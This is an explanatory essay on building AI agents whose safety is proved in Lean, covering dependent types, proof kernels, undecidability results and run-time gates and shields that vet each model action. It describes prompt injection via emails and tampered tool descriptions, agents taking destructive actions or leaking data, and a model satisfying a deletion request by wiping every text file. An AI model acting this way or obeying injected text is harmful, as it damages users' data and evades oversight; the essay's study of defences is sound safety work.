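# Correct-by-construction AI agents and the limits of code that proves its own safety

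## How a program can carry a proof of its own behaviour

A program's specification is a formal statement of what the program should do. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that a computer can check to show that the program meets its specification. A program is correct by construction when its author builds it together with this proof, in a language whose compiler rejects the program without the proof.

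Machine-checked proofs of software are well established outside AI. Examples in Wadler's *Propositions as Types* (2015) include CompCert, a C compiler, and 20,000 lines of browser plug-ins. The newer idea is to build AI agents this way. These systems run commands, edit files and send messages as well as answer questions. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on getting language models to write proofs about code, notes that agents have already taken destructive actions inside the computers they work on and accidentally made sensitive information public. Tests catch such faults only on inputs that somebody thought to try, whereas a proof holds for every input its statement covers.

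An agent whose own code was evidence of its safety would give people a good reason to trust it. James Payor, a researcher worried about the direction of AI, wants AI systems that people can trust for good reasons, and he is writing a new language for programs and proofs. He also warns that his language "isn't an answer to the whole thing". How much of the problem such a language could solve depends on what these proofs are and how a program comes to contain one.

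### Propositions as types

Most programmers know types as labels that stop silly mistakes. `Nat` is the type of natural numbers, `String` is the type of text, and `Nat → String` is the type of functions that take a natural number and return text. The compiler checks that the types match before the program runs, and reports an error if someone passes text to a function that takes a number.

Types can also keep track of proofs. In 1934, as Wadler recounts, the logician Haskell Curry observed that one can read the function type A → B as "A implies B", and that the type of any given function is then a provable proposition. William Howard extended the match to "and" and "or" in a manuscript that circulated from 1969 and was published in 1980. Under the resulting principle, called propositions as types, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a term (an expression of the language) that has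 that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them plus a label identifying which. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

Here is a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant:

```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
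```

The proposition stands before the `:=` and the proof after it. The proof is a tiny program that takes a pair apart and puts it back together in the other order. Had the author written `⟨a, b⟩` at the end, the compiler would have reported a type error, because a proof of A would be sitting where a proof of B belongs. A term like this one is a witness: its existence proves the proposition. A false proposition is a type with no terms at all. (Every function in a proof has to be total, which means that it returns a result for every input and never runs forever; otherwise an endless loop would pass as a proof of anything.)

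### Types that mention values

Nearly every property worth proving about software begins with "for every input" or "there is an output", which implication, "and" and "or" alone cannot express. To express those two phrases, Howard proposed what programmers now call dependent types, which are types that can mention values. In Payor's example, ordinary types let a programmer state that a function takes an array and returns an array, while dependent types let them state that it takes an array x and returns an array with the same elements as x in sorted order.

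Looking up an item in a list shows the step in miniature. In an ordinary language the position is just a number, and nothing stops a program from asking for item 7 of a list that has five items. The program then crashes, or worse, reads whatever happens to lie in memory beyond the list. Lean has a type for positions that cannot go wrong in this way:

```lean
structure Fin (n : Nat) where
  val  : Nat
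  isLt : val < n
```

A term of type `Fin n` is a number packed together with a proof that the number is below n. `Fin 3` therefore contains 0, 1 and 2, and `Fin 0` contains nothing. A lookup function can now demand a position of the right type:

```lean
def get (xs : Vector α n) (i : Fin n) : α
```

This function needs no error case because the same `n` is both the length of the list and the bound on the position. (The `α` stands for whatever type the items have.) An out-of-range call would need a proof of something false, so nobody can write one, and an empty list allows no calls at all.

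Numbers from a user, a file or a neural network come with no proof attached, so the program has to test them to get one. In an example from Lean's programming textbook, a search function runs the comparison `if h : i < arr.size`. If the comparison succeeds, the name `h` stands for a proof that `i` is in range, which the code in that branch can use. Otherwise, the function returns "nothing found". The comparison happens when the program runs, but the proof adds no work then because, as the Lean reference manual explains, the compiled program stores a `Fin n` (a number paired with a proof that it is less than `n`) exactly as it would store the number alone.

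If a programmer writes the literal 45 where Lean expects a `Fin 10`, the compiler accepts it without an error and uses 5, the remainder after division by 10. The program then uses the wrong position, even though the guarantee that the position is in range still holds.

### A value together with a proof

`Fin n` is a special case of the dependent pair, which combines a value with a proof that the value has property P. Lean's notation for it is `{ x : α // P x }`, the type of all x in α for which P holds. The Lean manual gives the even numbers as an example, `{ n : Nat // n % 2 = 0 }`. Constructing a term of this type requires both a number and a proof that the number is even.

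*Propositions as types* (Paulson, 2023) describes the two basic constructions of type theory, written Π and Σ. The type (Πx:A) B(x) contains the functions that take each x in A to a term of B(x), and it corresponds to "for every x in A, B(x)". The type (Σx:A) B(x) contains the pairs ⟨a, b⟩ in which a is in A and b is a term of B(a), and it corresponds to "there is an x in A such that B(x)". Nearly every specification has the form of a Σ inside a Π: for every input there is an output that stands in the right relation to it.

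For an agent, the signature might look like this:

```lean
def act (s : State) : { a : Action // Safe s a }
```

For every state `s`, the function `act` returns an action `a` and a proof that `a` is safe in `s`. If its body returned only an action, it would not compile. The guarantee depends on `Safe`, which somebody has to define as a precise relation between states and actions. If they carelessly define it as a relation that always holds, any action can be proved safe. Similarly, Ben Lynn points out in *Bug-free Code* that no language can stop a programmer who meant to detect palindromes from writing a correct program that reverses text.

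### The kernel

A system with all this machinery is a large program, and large programs have bugs. Proof assistants therefore leave the final check to a small component, the kernel, which "does nothing other than check proof terms", in the words of the Lean manual. ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the kernel works out the type of the term offered as a proof and compares it with the theorem as stated. The two don't have to be written identically, because the kernel first carries out any computation inside them, so a type mentioning 2 + 2 agrees with one mentioning 4. Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq, divides the work in the same way, and its manual calls the principle the de Bruijn criterion.

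Finding a proof can take any amount of ingenuity, but the mathematician, search program or language model that finds it only proposes terms, which a small program called the kernel then checks. A bug in the search program can waste time, but it cannot make a false theorem pass. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, puts the size of such a kernel at a few thousand lines, short enough for a person to read, and Lean now ships with several independent kernels, two of them verified. People can therefore use a proof written by an AI system without trusting the system. The Lean manual classes unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking them with more than one kernel. It adds that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one anyone intended.

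Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks people oversell propositions as types. He writes that all of today's main proof assistants keep propositions and types apart, and that the idea proved unworkable for actual proofs in AUTOMATH, the first system to treat the two as the same. One difficulty is that if the logarithm function takes a number together with a proof that the number is positive, log 3 seems to depend on which proof was supplied, which no mathematician wants. Lean fits his description. According to its manual, Lean puts propositions in a separate compartment named `Prop`, treats any two proofs of the same proposition as interchangeable, and erases proofs from compiled code.

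His correction is right about the history, but it has little effect on how the principle is used here. In Lean and Rocq, a proof is still a term, and the kernel still checks the proof by checking the term's type. This happens before the program starts. The proof is in the source code but not in the compiled program, so a running program has no proof to inspect.

### Program and proof, together or apart

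So far the program and its proof have been a single term. Verification engineers call this an intrinsic proof. For example, *Proving properties*, part of the hacspec project's documentation, describes a function that computes remainders modulo 3329 for the encryption scheme Kyber. The function's definition includes the proof that the remainder is correct.

A program and its proof can also be two separate things. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this approach, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s for operating systems that have to run untrusted application code fast. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), the operating system first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure that computes, from any program, a logical formula stating that the program never takes an unsafe step. It also contains the axioms that a proof may use and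 a precondition, which states what the operating system guarantees when the program starts. The producer of the code proves the formula for its own program and ships the proof with the binary. The operating system checks the proof against the binary and, if the proof is valid, runs the program with no further checks.

In the worked example, the operating system keeps a table with one entry per user, and each entry has two words, a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both words of its own entry, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. It may not access any other entry. The procedure goes through the program from the last instruction to the first and collects the condition under which each read or write is permitted. The producer must then prove that all of these conditions follow from the precondition. If an attacker alters the binary or the proof on the way,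 the altered version either fails the check or still obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on network packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants to see. They wrote the filters by hand in assembly language. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made safe by any of the other methods they compared. A program found all the proofs automatically, but the filters contained no loops. Proving a loop safe requires an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and a person or a program has to find it. Necula and Lee named automating proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use.

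Language models have made that obstacle look smaller, and the scheme has come back. Khachaturov (2026), in *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, teaches it to Cambridge students as a pattern for AI-written code, in which a person supplies the specification, the AI system supplies the code and proof, and the compiler checks them. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) applies the proof to individual actions instead of the program. An agent submits each action with a certificate that the action satisfies an agreed rule, and the recipient can check the certificate without knowing how the agent works. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the term "proof-carrying" to commitments between AI agents.

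Or someone can write the program first and prove things about it later. de Moura reports an experiment by his colleague Kim Morrison, in which the AI model Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Only then did Claude state and prove the main theorem, which is that for any data and any compression level,

```
decompress (compress data level) = data
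```

provided that the data is smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes. The size limit has nothing to do with compression; de Moura calls it an artefact of the way the AI built the proof. The equation is a strong guarantee against corrupted files. It is also a narrow one, since a "compressor" that left its input untouched would satisfy it too.

There is little logical difference between a proof added later and one built in. Suppose `f` is a finished program and `h` is a theorem that `P x (f x)` holds for every `x`. Then `fun x => ⟨f x, h x⟩` is a program of the same type as one that had its proof from the start. The difference is in the order of work. An author who has to produce the proof along with the program will choose a program that is easy to prove things about. When the program comes first, as with a trained neural network, it can run whether or not anyone ever finishes the proof, and its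 form may make every attempt at a proof fail.

### Where an agent fits in

An agent is a policy in a loop with an environment. The policy is the function that turns the agent's observations into an action. The action changes the environment, which may be a file system, a bank account or a room with people in it, and the agent's next observation comes from the changed environment.

Present-day agents consist of two very different materials. One is ordinary code: the loop itself, the part that reads the model's requests and carries them out, the permission checks, the memory. The other is the weights, the numbers in a neural network that training sets. The code that runs a neural network is fairly short and consists largely of multiplication and addition, so one could prove it correct and learn next to nothing about what the agent will do. Two agents with identical code can behave in opposite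 ways because their weights differ. In type notation the policy has two inputs, the weights and the observations so far:

```lean
def policy (w : Weights) (obs : History) : Action
```

To make part of an agent correct by construction for a property P, a programmer must build a term whose type states that the part has P. This is already possible for some parts and properties. For example, a programmer can use `Fin n` to rule out out-of-range lookups in an agent's memory. Other properties cannot yet be stated as types, because nobody has defined them formally. Nobody has written down "does no harm to its user", for instance, as a relation between histories and actions.

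A property can relate to the weights, w, in three ways. It can hold for all w, so that no amount of training can break it. It can hold only for the specific weights of one trained network, so that any change to them requires a new proof. Or it can hold for the procedure that produced w. For example, the training program may adjust the weights exactly as its specification prescribes, regardless of what the trained network does.

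## What typed proofs can state, and which safe programs they shut out

An attempt to make part of an agent correct by construction can fail in three ways. The language may be unable to express the property, the property may hold but have no proof, or a proof may exist that no human or machine finds. People arguing about provably safe AI often confuse these failures and use a theorem about one as evidence about another.

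Halting shows the difference between stating a property, proving it, and deciding it by algorithm. It takes one line to state that a program p stops on an input x: there is a number n such that p has stopped after n steps. If p stops, a record of the run proves it, but if p runs forever, there may be no proof that it does. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into those that stop and those that don't.

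### Stating what happens in an endless run

Dependent types can state nearly everything that mathematicians can define. (One exception is truth itself. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, a consistent language that can express arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true.) Properties of runs that never end need no special machinery. If `run n` is the state of an agent after n steps, two typical requirements look like this:

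```lean
∀ n, Ok (run n)
∀ n, Asked (run n) → ∃ m, n ≤ m ∧ Answered (run m)
```

The first line states that the agent never leaves the acceptable states, and the second that every request eventually gets an answer. No finite amount of testing could confirm either property.

Lean also has a more direct way to describe endless processes. The release notes for *Lean 4.25.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2025) introduce the keyword `coinductive`, with infinite sequences of transitions as the example. A state begins such a sequence if it has a transition to another state that also begins one. As an ordinary inductive definition, this would hold for no state, because it has no base case. As a coinductive definition, it holds for every state from which transitions can continue forever. Rocq has had such definitions for longer, and *Coco* (Kim, Nam and Hur, 2026) automates much of the bookkeeping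 they require.

So the language is seldom the obstacle to stating a safety property. Some properties, such as harmlessness, still lack a formal definition, and a more expressive logic wouldn't supply one.

### Why every function has to finish

Functions in proofs have to be total because an endless loop could otherwise prove anything. Such a loop takes one line:

```lean
theorem anything (P : Prop) : P := anything P
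```

Read as a program, a circular proof takes any proposition P and is supposed to return a proof of P, which it gets by calling itself. The program never returns, so it never produces a bad proof, but its types match, and a checker that looked only at types would accept it as a proof of 1 = 2. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* describes the circle as "proposition P is true because proposition P is true". Lean therefore rejects a recursive definition in a proof unless there is evidence that the recursion ends, usually that each call works on a smaller piece of the input or that some measure shrinks with every call.

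Lean looks for this evidence automatically and sometimes misses it. In one of the manual's examples, a function counts down from n by testing `n == 0` and then calling itself on n − 1. The function obviously terminates, but Lean rejects it. Lean accepts it if the programmer writes `n = 0` instead, because that gives the automation a proposition it can use. Lean's termination check is sound, meaning that every function it accepts terminates, but incomplete, meaning that it rejects some functions that terminate.

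A programmer can also mark a function `partial`, which turns off the termination check. The kernel then has access to almost nothing about the function except its type, and requires only that the return type has at least one term. The type can still guarantee safety. If it promises an action together with a proof that the action is safe, then any action the function returns is safe, though the function may never return.

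David Turner's *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) proposed totality as a discipline for everyday code and examined its drawbacks. Every operation must return a result for every input, so Turner defined 0/0 as 0. The sorting algorithm quicksort breaks his rule that each recursive call must work on a part of its argument, but a tree-based algorithm that makes exactly the same comparisons obeys it. He found that about 80% of the algorithms he ordinarily wrote already fitted the discipline. He had a crude workaround for the others. If the programmer can compute an upper bound on the number of steps, the function can take that number as an extra input and count down.

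### The interpreter a total language cannot contain

Some total functions stay out of reach all the same. Take a total language, number its programs, and suppose that one of them is an interpreter: `eval(n, x)` runs program n on input x and returns the result. Then the language also contains

```
d(n) = eval(n, n) + 1
```

This program has a number too, say k. Running it on its own number gives

```
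d(k) = eval(k, k) + 1 = d(k) + 1
```

and no number equals itself plus one. Adding 1 is harmless, and so is using an input twice, so the interpreter cannot exist. An ordinary language escapes the contradiction because d(k) simply runs forever.

Turner thought programmers could accept this limit. A slightly stronger total language can contain the interpreter for the weaker one, and so on. A total language can also contain its own compiler, because a compiler translates programs without running them. A coding agent written as a total Lean program could therefore write Lean programs, compile them and pass them to the operating system, but it could not contain a total function that runs every one of them to the end.

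In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) built a self-interpreter for F-omega, a small typed language in which all programs terminate. For years, people had taken the argument using d to rule out self-interpreters for any such language. The definition of d uses n twice, once as the code of a function and once as that function's input. In Brown and Palsberg's scheme, the type of a piece of code depends on the type of the program it encodes, so the type checker can reject this double use and block the contradiction.

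Brown and Palsberg's self-interpreter is a real result, but a narrow one. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, noticed that their definition allows a self-interpreter for practically any total language with numbers and pairs, and concluded that the field needed a better definition. Their interpreter recovers a program from its representation, which is less than evaluating a program that arrives as text. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, considered programs that arrive as text. They gave all code a single type, as when every program is a string, and put the type checker inside the interpreter, where it reports ill-typed programs as errors. Under these conditions, the contradiction came back. Their case is the one that applies to an agent that receives code as text.

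### Agents that never stop

An email assistant ought to be running next month, which seems to conflict with a rule that every function must finish. But the rule applies to each function call, and an agent can make endlessly many calls. The simplest design is a total step function that an outer loop repeats:

```lean
def run (s₀ : State) (obs : Nat → Observation) : Nat → State
  | 0     => s₀
  | n + 1 => step (run s₀ obs n) (obs n)
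```

To prove that the agent never leaves the acceptable states, the programmer finds an invariant, shows that it holds in `s₀`, and shows that `step` preserves it for every observation. It follows by induction on n that the invariant holds after n steps. The theorem covers every possible sequence of observations `obs`, so it holds even if the environment reacts to what the agent does. The outer loop that keeps calling `step` can be a couple of lines of ordinary code.

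Another design treats an endless conversation as a single object. Turner described an operating system as a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses, which must produce the next response before it calls itself again. Conor McBride, a designer of dependently typed languages, also argued on the Haskell-Cafe mailing list (2007) that an operating system has to stay responsive and that a total program over infinite data can guarantee this. His example is a type for someone who asks a question, accepts any answer, and always has another question ready. Lean's own `coinductive` keyword covers only predicates, but the library *Coinductive* (2026), listed in the Reservoir package index, adds coinductive data types.

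If a single step might run too long, the programmer can give it a budget. McBride, in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, measures this budget in "petrol". Each recursive call uses one unit, and a computation that runs out returns "no" instead of a result. More petrol can turn a "no" into an answer but never changes an answer already given. A total language can then describe any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and run it for as long as someone keeps supplying petrol. Budgets also make interpreters possible. Greg Brown, in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, wrote a kind of interpreter for a total language in that same language. The diagonal trick doesn't rule this out, because a program that tries to simulate itself runs out of fuel.

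Totality restricts an agent very little, but the designer has to decide what the agent does when it reaches its step limit, and the safety proof has to cover that case too.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People who think that provable safety is impossible usually appeal to Henry Rice's 1953 theorem. As stated in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015), the theorem is that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of partial computable functions from the programs that compute them. "Partial" means that the program may run forever on some inputs, and "non-trivial" means that some of these functions have the property and some lack it. The theorem covers only what programs compute, and properties of their text can be easy to decide, such as whether it contains the word `delete`.

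The proof is short for a safety property such as never wiping the disk. Suppose an algorithm could tell, for every agent, whether it has this property. For any program M and input x, we can write an agent that runs M on x without touching the disk and then wipes the disk. This agent wipes the disk exactly when M halts on x, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

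Several papers infer from results like this that nobody can make a powerful AI system safe. The best known is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety.

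The reply is right because Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the right verdict on every program, but not a correct verdict on one program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also notes this limit while applying the theorem to "intelligent moral machines". A programmer who writes `act` together with its proof doesn't need an algorithm that works for every program. The kernel isn't such an algorithm either, since it only checks the text of a proof and rejects safe programs that come without one.

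Rice's theorem does limit plans to build a program first and verify it afterward. If training can produce an arbitrary program, no verifier can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish.

Guaranteed termination doesn't by itself make safety decidable. If the agent above is changed to run M for only n steps on turn n, and to wipe the disk if M has stopped by then, every turn finishes. But deciding whether the agent is safe on all turns still requires deciding whether M ever stops. Hoyrup worked out exactly which properties remain decidable when every program in the language terminates, and "never misbehaves on any input" is not among them.

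### Machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility but draw the opposite conclusion from it. They assume a judge, a computable function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is aligned with human values. No verifier can tell for every model whether the judge would return true for all of its outputs, because somebody could build a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted. But a designer can start with a finite set of parts proven to have this property and combine them using operations that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

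Their worked case is halting. One layer of a neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. If the input is also of fixed size, L bits, then a verifier could in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and ask the judge about each output. Melo and colleagues call this decidable but intractable, and they are putting it mildly: a prompt of a hundred characters, at eight bits each, already allows 2^800 inputs. They therefore prefer to run the judge alongside the model:

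```lean
def guarded (i : Input) : Output :=
  let o := model i
  if judge i o then o else fallback i
```

If the judge approves the fallback for every input, it approves every output of `guarded`, whatever the model does.

Loops are a problem for this scheme because they may never end. A language model generates text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which it is not guaranteed to do, so developers already cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent runs the model inside another loop. Melo and colleagues propose limiting that loop too, with a counter or a hidden parameter that eventually forces the system into a final state. They suggest a practical bound, on the order of 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000, and about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

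The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. It needs a computable judge, and the paper leaves open how to find one. It also needs a fallback that is acceptable in every situation, which is plausible for a chatbot that can decline to answer but much less so for a system steering a car. The judge checks one output at a time, so it may miss damage done through a series of steps that each look fine. Halting is the only property the paper shows is preserved when parts are combined. Alignment comes only from the judge, so the result is closer to a proof about an output filter than to a proof that an agent built from aligned parts is aligned. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not guarantee it. Even decidability depends on inputs of a fixed size, as the agent that simulates M for n steps shows.

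Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises a different objection in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He grants that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But an AI system that rewrites itself will pass through many configurations, and by Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, no algorithm can decide which statements hold in all finite structures. He adds a version of Rice's theorem for self-modification: no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

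The conclusion is too strong, for the same reason as before. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification applies to modification rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A designer would look for a rule that never does this, and would prove that once, for the rule. Such a rule could require a proof of safety from each successor, though Löb's theorem poses a difficulty for this approach. Gumbau Mezquita does establish that no checker can be sound, complete and fast for all systems, but correct-by-construction methods give up completeness from the start.

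### Safe programs that have no proof

A checker that gives up completeness rejects some safe programs, and no amount of ingenuity would get some of them through. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list has sentences it can neither prove nor refute. McBride notes that for every total language there are therefore terminating functions, including the language's own evaluator, whose termination the language can state but not prove.

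If Lean's logic is consistent, some safe agents cannot be proved safe in Lean. For example, an agent could answer email and, on turn n, also check whether the nth text in a list of all possible texts is a valid Lean proof of 0 = 1. If it is, the agent wipes the disk. Assuming Lean's logic is consistent, no such proof exists, so the agent never wipes the disk. But proving this in Lean would require proving that Lean's logic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

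Someone who trusted that Lean is consistent could add its consistency as an axiom, and the proof would then succeed. The enlarged system would still have truths it could not prove, much as each language in Turner's hierarchy cannot express its own interpreter.

A simpler remedy is to put a guard like `guarded` in front of the disk. The guarded agent never wipes the disk, and this can be proved in a few lines without mentioning consistency. If the original agent was safe, the guard never blocks anything, so the two agents behave identically. Gödel's theorem therefore shuts out the original program, but a version with the same behaviour can be proved safe. This works whenever a program can check the safety of a single action, a safe fallback exists, and each turn provably finishes. It fails when the safety of an action depends on consequences that no program can compute in advance.

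People don't want to build agents that search for contradictions in Lean anyway. A programmer who writes a safe program usually has some reason for thinking it safe, and that reason is often the outline of a proof. Training a network doesn't produce such an outline. A network with billions of weights may well be safe, and a proof of its safety may well exist. A program that tried every text in order of length would eventually find a proof if one exists, but the search could take longer than the age of the universe.

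## Checking every action of an untrusted model

A language model's output is text, and text moves no money until ordinary code reads it and calls a bank. A programmer can write that code so that it carries out an action only if the action comes with a proof of safety. The model then proposes actions, and a small typed function, here called a gate, either releases the proposal or puts another action in its place:

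```lean
def gate (s : State) (h : Inv s) (proposed : Action) :
    { a : Action // ∀ e, Inv (next s a e) } :=
  if ok : Allowed s proposed then ⟨proposed, sound s proposed h ok⟩
  else fallback s h
```

`Inv` is the invariant, and `next s a e` is the state that follows `s` if the agent takes action `a` and event `e` happens in the environment. The gate returns an action with a proof that the invariant will still hold afterwards, whichever event happens. If the proposed action passes the test `Allowed`, the theorem `sound` supplies that proof. Otherwise `fallback` supplies a different action with its own proof.

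Melo and colleagues' `guarded` function checked each output separately. This gate requires a proof `h` about the current state and returns a proof about the next state, which the next turn uses as its `h`. The code does not refer to the model's weights.

### Why the guarantee covers every policy

Suppose the invariant holds in the starting state, and every state that satisfies it has at least one permitted action that preserves it, whatever the environment does. Then an agent whose actions all pass through such a gate always satisfies the invariant, whatever its policy.

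The proof uses the same induction on the number of steps as the proof for an agent with a total step function. The induction step holds because the gate returns every action, whether the model's proposal or the fallback, with a proof that the invariant holds in the next state. This argument does not depend on where the proposal came from, so it still holds if the model is broken, controlled by an attacker, or retrained halfway through the run.

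In Lean, the designer has to write `fallback` as a function that computes a safe action. A proof that a safe action exists is not enough on its own to build the gate, because Lean erases proofs from compiled code.

Consider an agent that spends money from an account. The account holds 100, and the balance must never fall below 20. The state is the balance, and the gate is short enough to write out in full:

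```lean
def pay (balance request : Nat) (h : 20 ≤ balance) :
    { amount : Nat // amount + 20 ≤ balance } :=
  if ok : request + 20 ≤ balance then ⟨request, ok⟩
  else ⟨0, by omega⟩
```

`omega` is Lean's automatic procedure for simple arithmetic. Here it proves that a payment of 0 is acceptable, which follows from `h`. If the model asks for 50, then 40, then 10, the run goes like this:

| Balance before | Request | Request + 20 | Paid | Balance after |
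|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The second request would have left 10 in the account, below the minimum of 20, so the gate replaces it with 0 and the run ends at 40. Even if every request were for a million, the balance would still be at least 20.

The theorem leaves the choice of fallback open. A gate could pay 30 towards the request for 40, which is the most the floor allows, but the balance would then be 20 and the later request for 10 would get nothing. A gate that always paid 0 would also satisfy the theorem. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate written in Lean for agents that use tools. When the gate denies a call, the model can correct the call using the gate's feedback, or Lean can repair it and prove the repaired version acceptable.

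### Shields for learning agents

The idea is older than language-model agents. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and its errors can do damage if it controls a machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a "shield" between the learner and the machine. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

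An algorithm computes the shield's invariant from a specification and a rough finite-state model of the environment, both of which the engineer supplies. The algorithm turns them into a game in which the environment picks each observation and the system picks each action. It then finds the winning region, the states from which the system can avoid every unsafe state forever, whatever the environment does. The invariant is that the system stays in this region. Every state in the region has an action that keeps the system there, so a fallback always exists.

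Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, and up to one litre per second flows out. To limit wear, each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds could add six litres while nothing flows out. It has to act while the level is still safe, since a monitor that responded only to an overflow would be too late.

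Alshiekh and colleagues prove on paper that the shield enforces the specification. They also prove that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the rough model could then cause a violation. The shield has to stay in place after training, since a learner whose unsafe choices always get corrected may never learn to avoid them. (Designers can also build constraints into the network itself.)

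A model with finitely many states suits a car less well than a tank, because a car's position and speed vary continuously. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) instead describes the car's motion with differential equations and proves, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that a certain set of control choices keeps the car safe. The controller attaches a condition to each choice. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that one formula states when accelerating is safe and another when braking is safe. From this model, a tool derives two run-time checks and proves them correct. The controller monitor checks that an action is among the verified choices, and the model monitor checks that the world has moved as the equations predict. The safety theorem holds for any learning algorithm as long as the model is accurate,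 and its proof again relies on an invariant.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting positions. An ordinary learner crashed from 10,492, and the monitored learner crashed from none. But the monitored car fell too far behind the car ahead from 12,375 positions and followed it steadily from only 473, compared with 72 for the ordinary learner. The theorem did not rule this out because it covered only safety, and braking too much is safe. When they added small random shifts in position that the model did not include, the monitored learner crashed from five starting positions.

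Later work, such as *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), still builds on these monitors.

### Gates for language-model agents

Language-model agents act on mailboxes, files and accounts, so their designers usually don't need differential equations. But these agents read text written by strangers. An email may contain an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an attacker, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

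*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes that an agent write its whole plan as a small program before it reads any email, and that a verifier check the plan before anything runs. Instructions in an email then can't add steps, because the plan is already written. An attacker could still tamper with a tool's description, which the model reads while planning. To guard against this, a policy can forbid any plan in which fetched mail ends up in a message to an outside address, and the verifier searches the plan for any path by which that could happen.

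Meijer also considers a request to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The model writes a shorter plan that deletes `*.txt`, meaning every text file, and the plan meets the stated condition that both files are gone. Meijer's specification of the deletion tool adds the condition that files not matching the pattern stay. The plan as a whole also needs a condition that all files other than `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` stay, because otherwise deleting every text file still counts as success.

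The article contains no theorem about agents and no experiment. Meijer expects planning in code to improve an agent's reasoning, but does not measure how this affects the agent's usefulness.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also checks plans before they run. It describes a workflow as a graph of steps, each with a precondition and a postcondition. Lean checks that every precondition follows from what earlier steps have established. For example, the check catches a step that is supposed to verify a bug fix but has no access to the evidence from the step that made the fix.

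The proof assumes that if a step starts in a situation that satisfies the precondition, the model can bring about one that satisfies the postcondition. The invariant theorem for gates does not require this assumption. Because a model that ignores its instructions would break the proof's guarantee, Wang and colleagues also inspect what happened in each run. They check conditions with Lean where they can, use Python programs for some others, and have a language model judge those written only in English.

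Workflows that passed the check performed better. Wang and colleagues compared three passing and three failing workflows on each of two benchmarks, using five models. On 50 hard programming problems, the passing workflows solved 58.27% and the failing ones 43.47%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the passing workflows scored 36.60% and the failing ones 27.53%. With so few workflows in each group, passing the check may partly be a sign that a workflow was carefully written. A language model wrote the preconditions and postconditions. Human reviewers found errors in 36 out of 1,460, and correcting them changed no verdict. The benchmarks measure competence, so the scores are not evidence that a checked workflow is safer against an attacker.

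*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) checks each action using a certificate, a Lean structure that contains the action, the states before and after it, and proofs of its precondition and postcondition. Certificates form a chain if each action starts in the state where the previous one ended. Lean has checked a theorem that every step in such a chain is safe, meaning that it satisfies the stated conditions.

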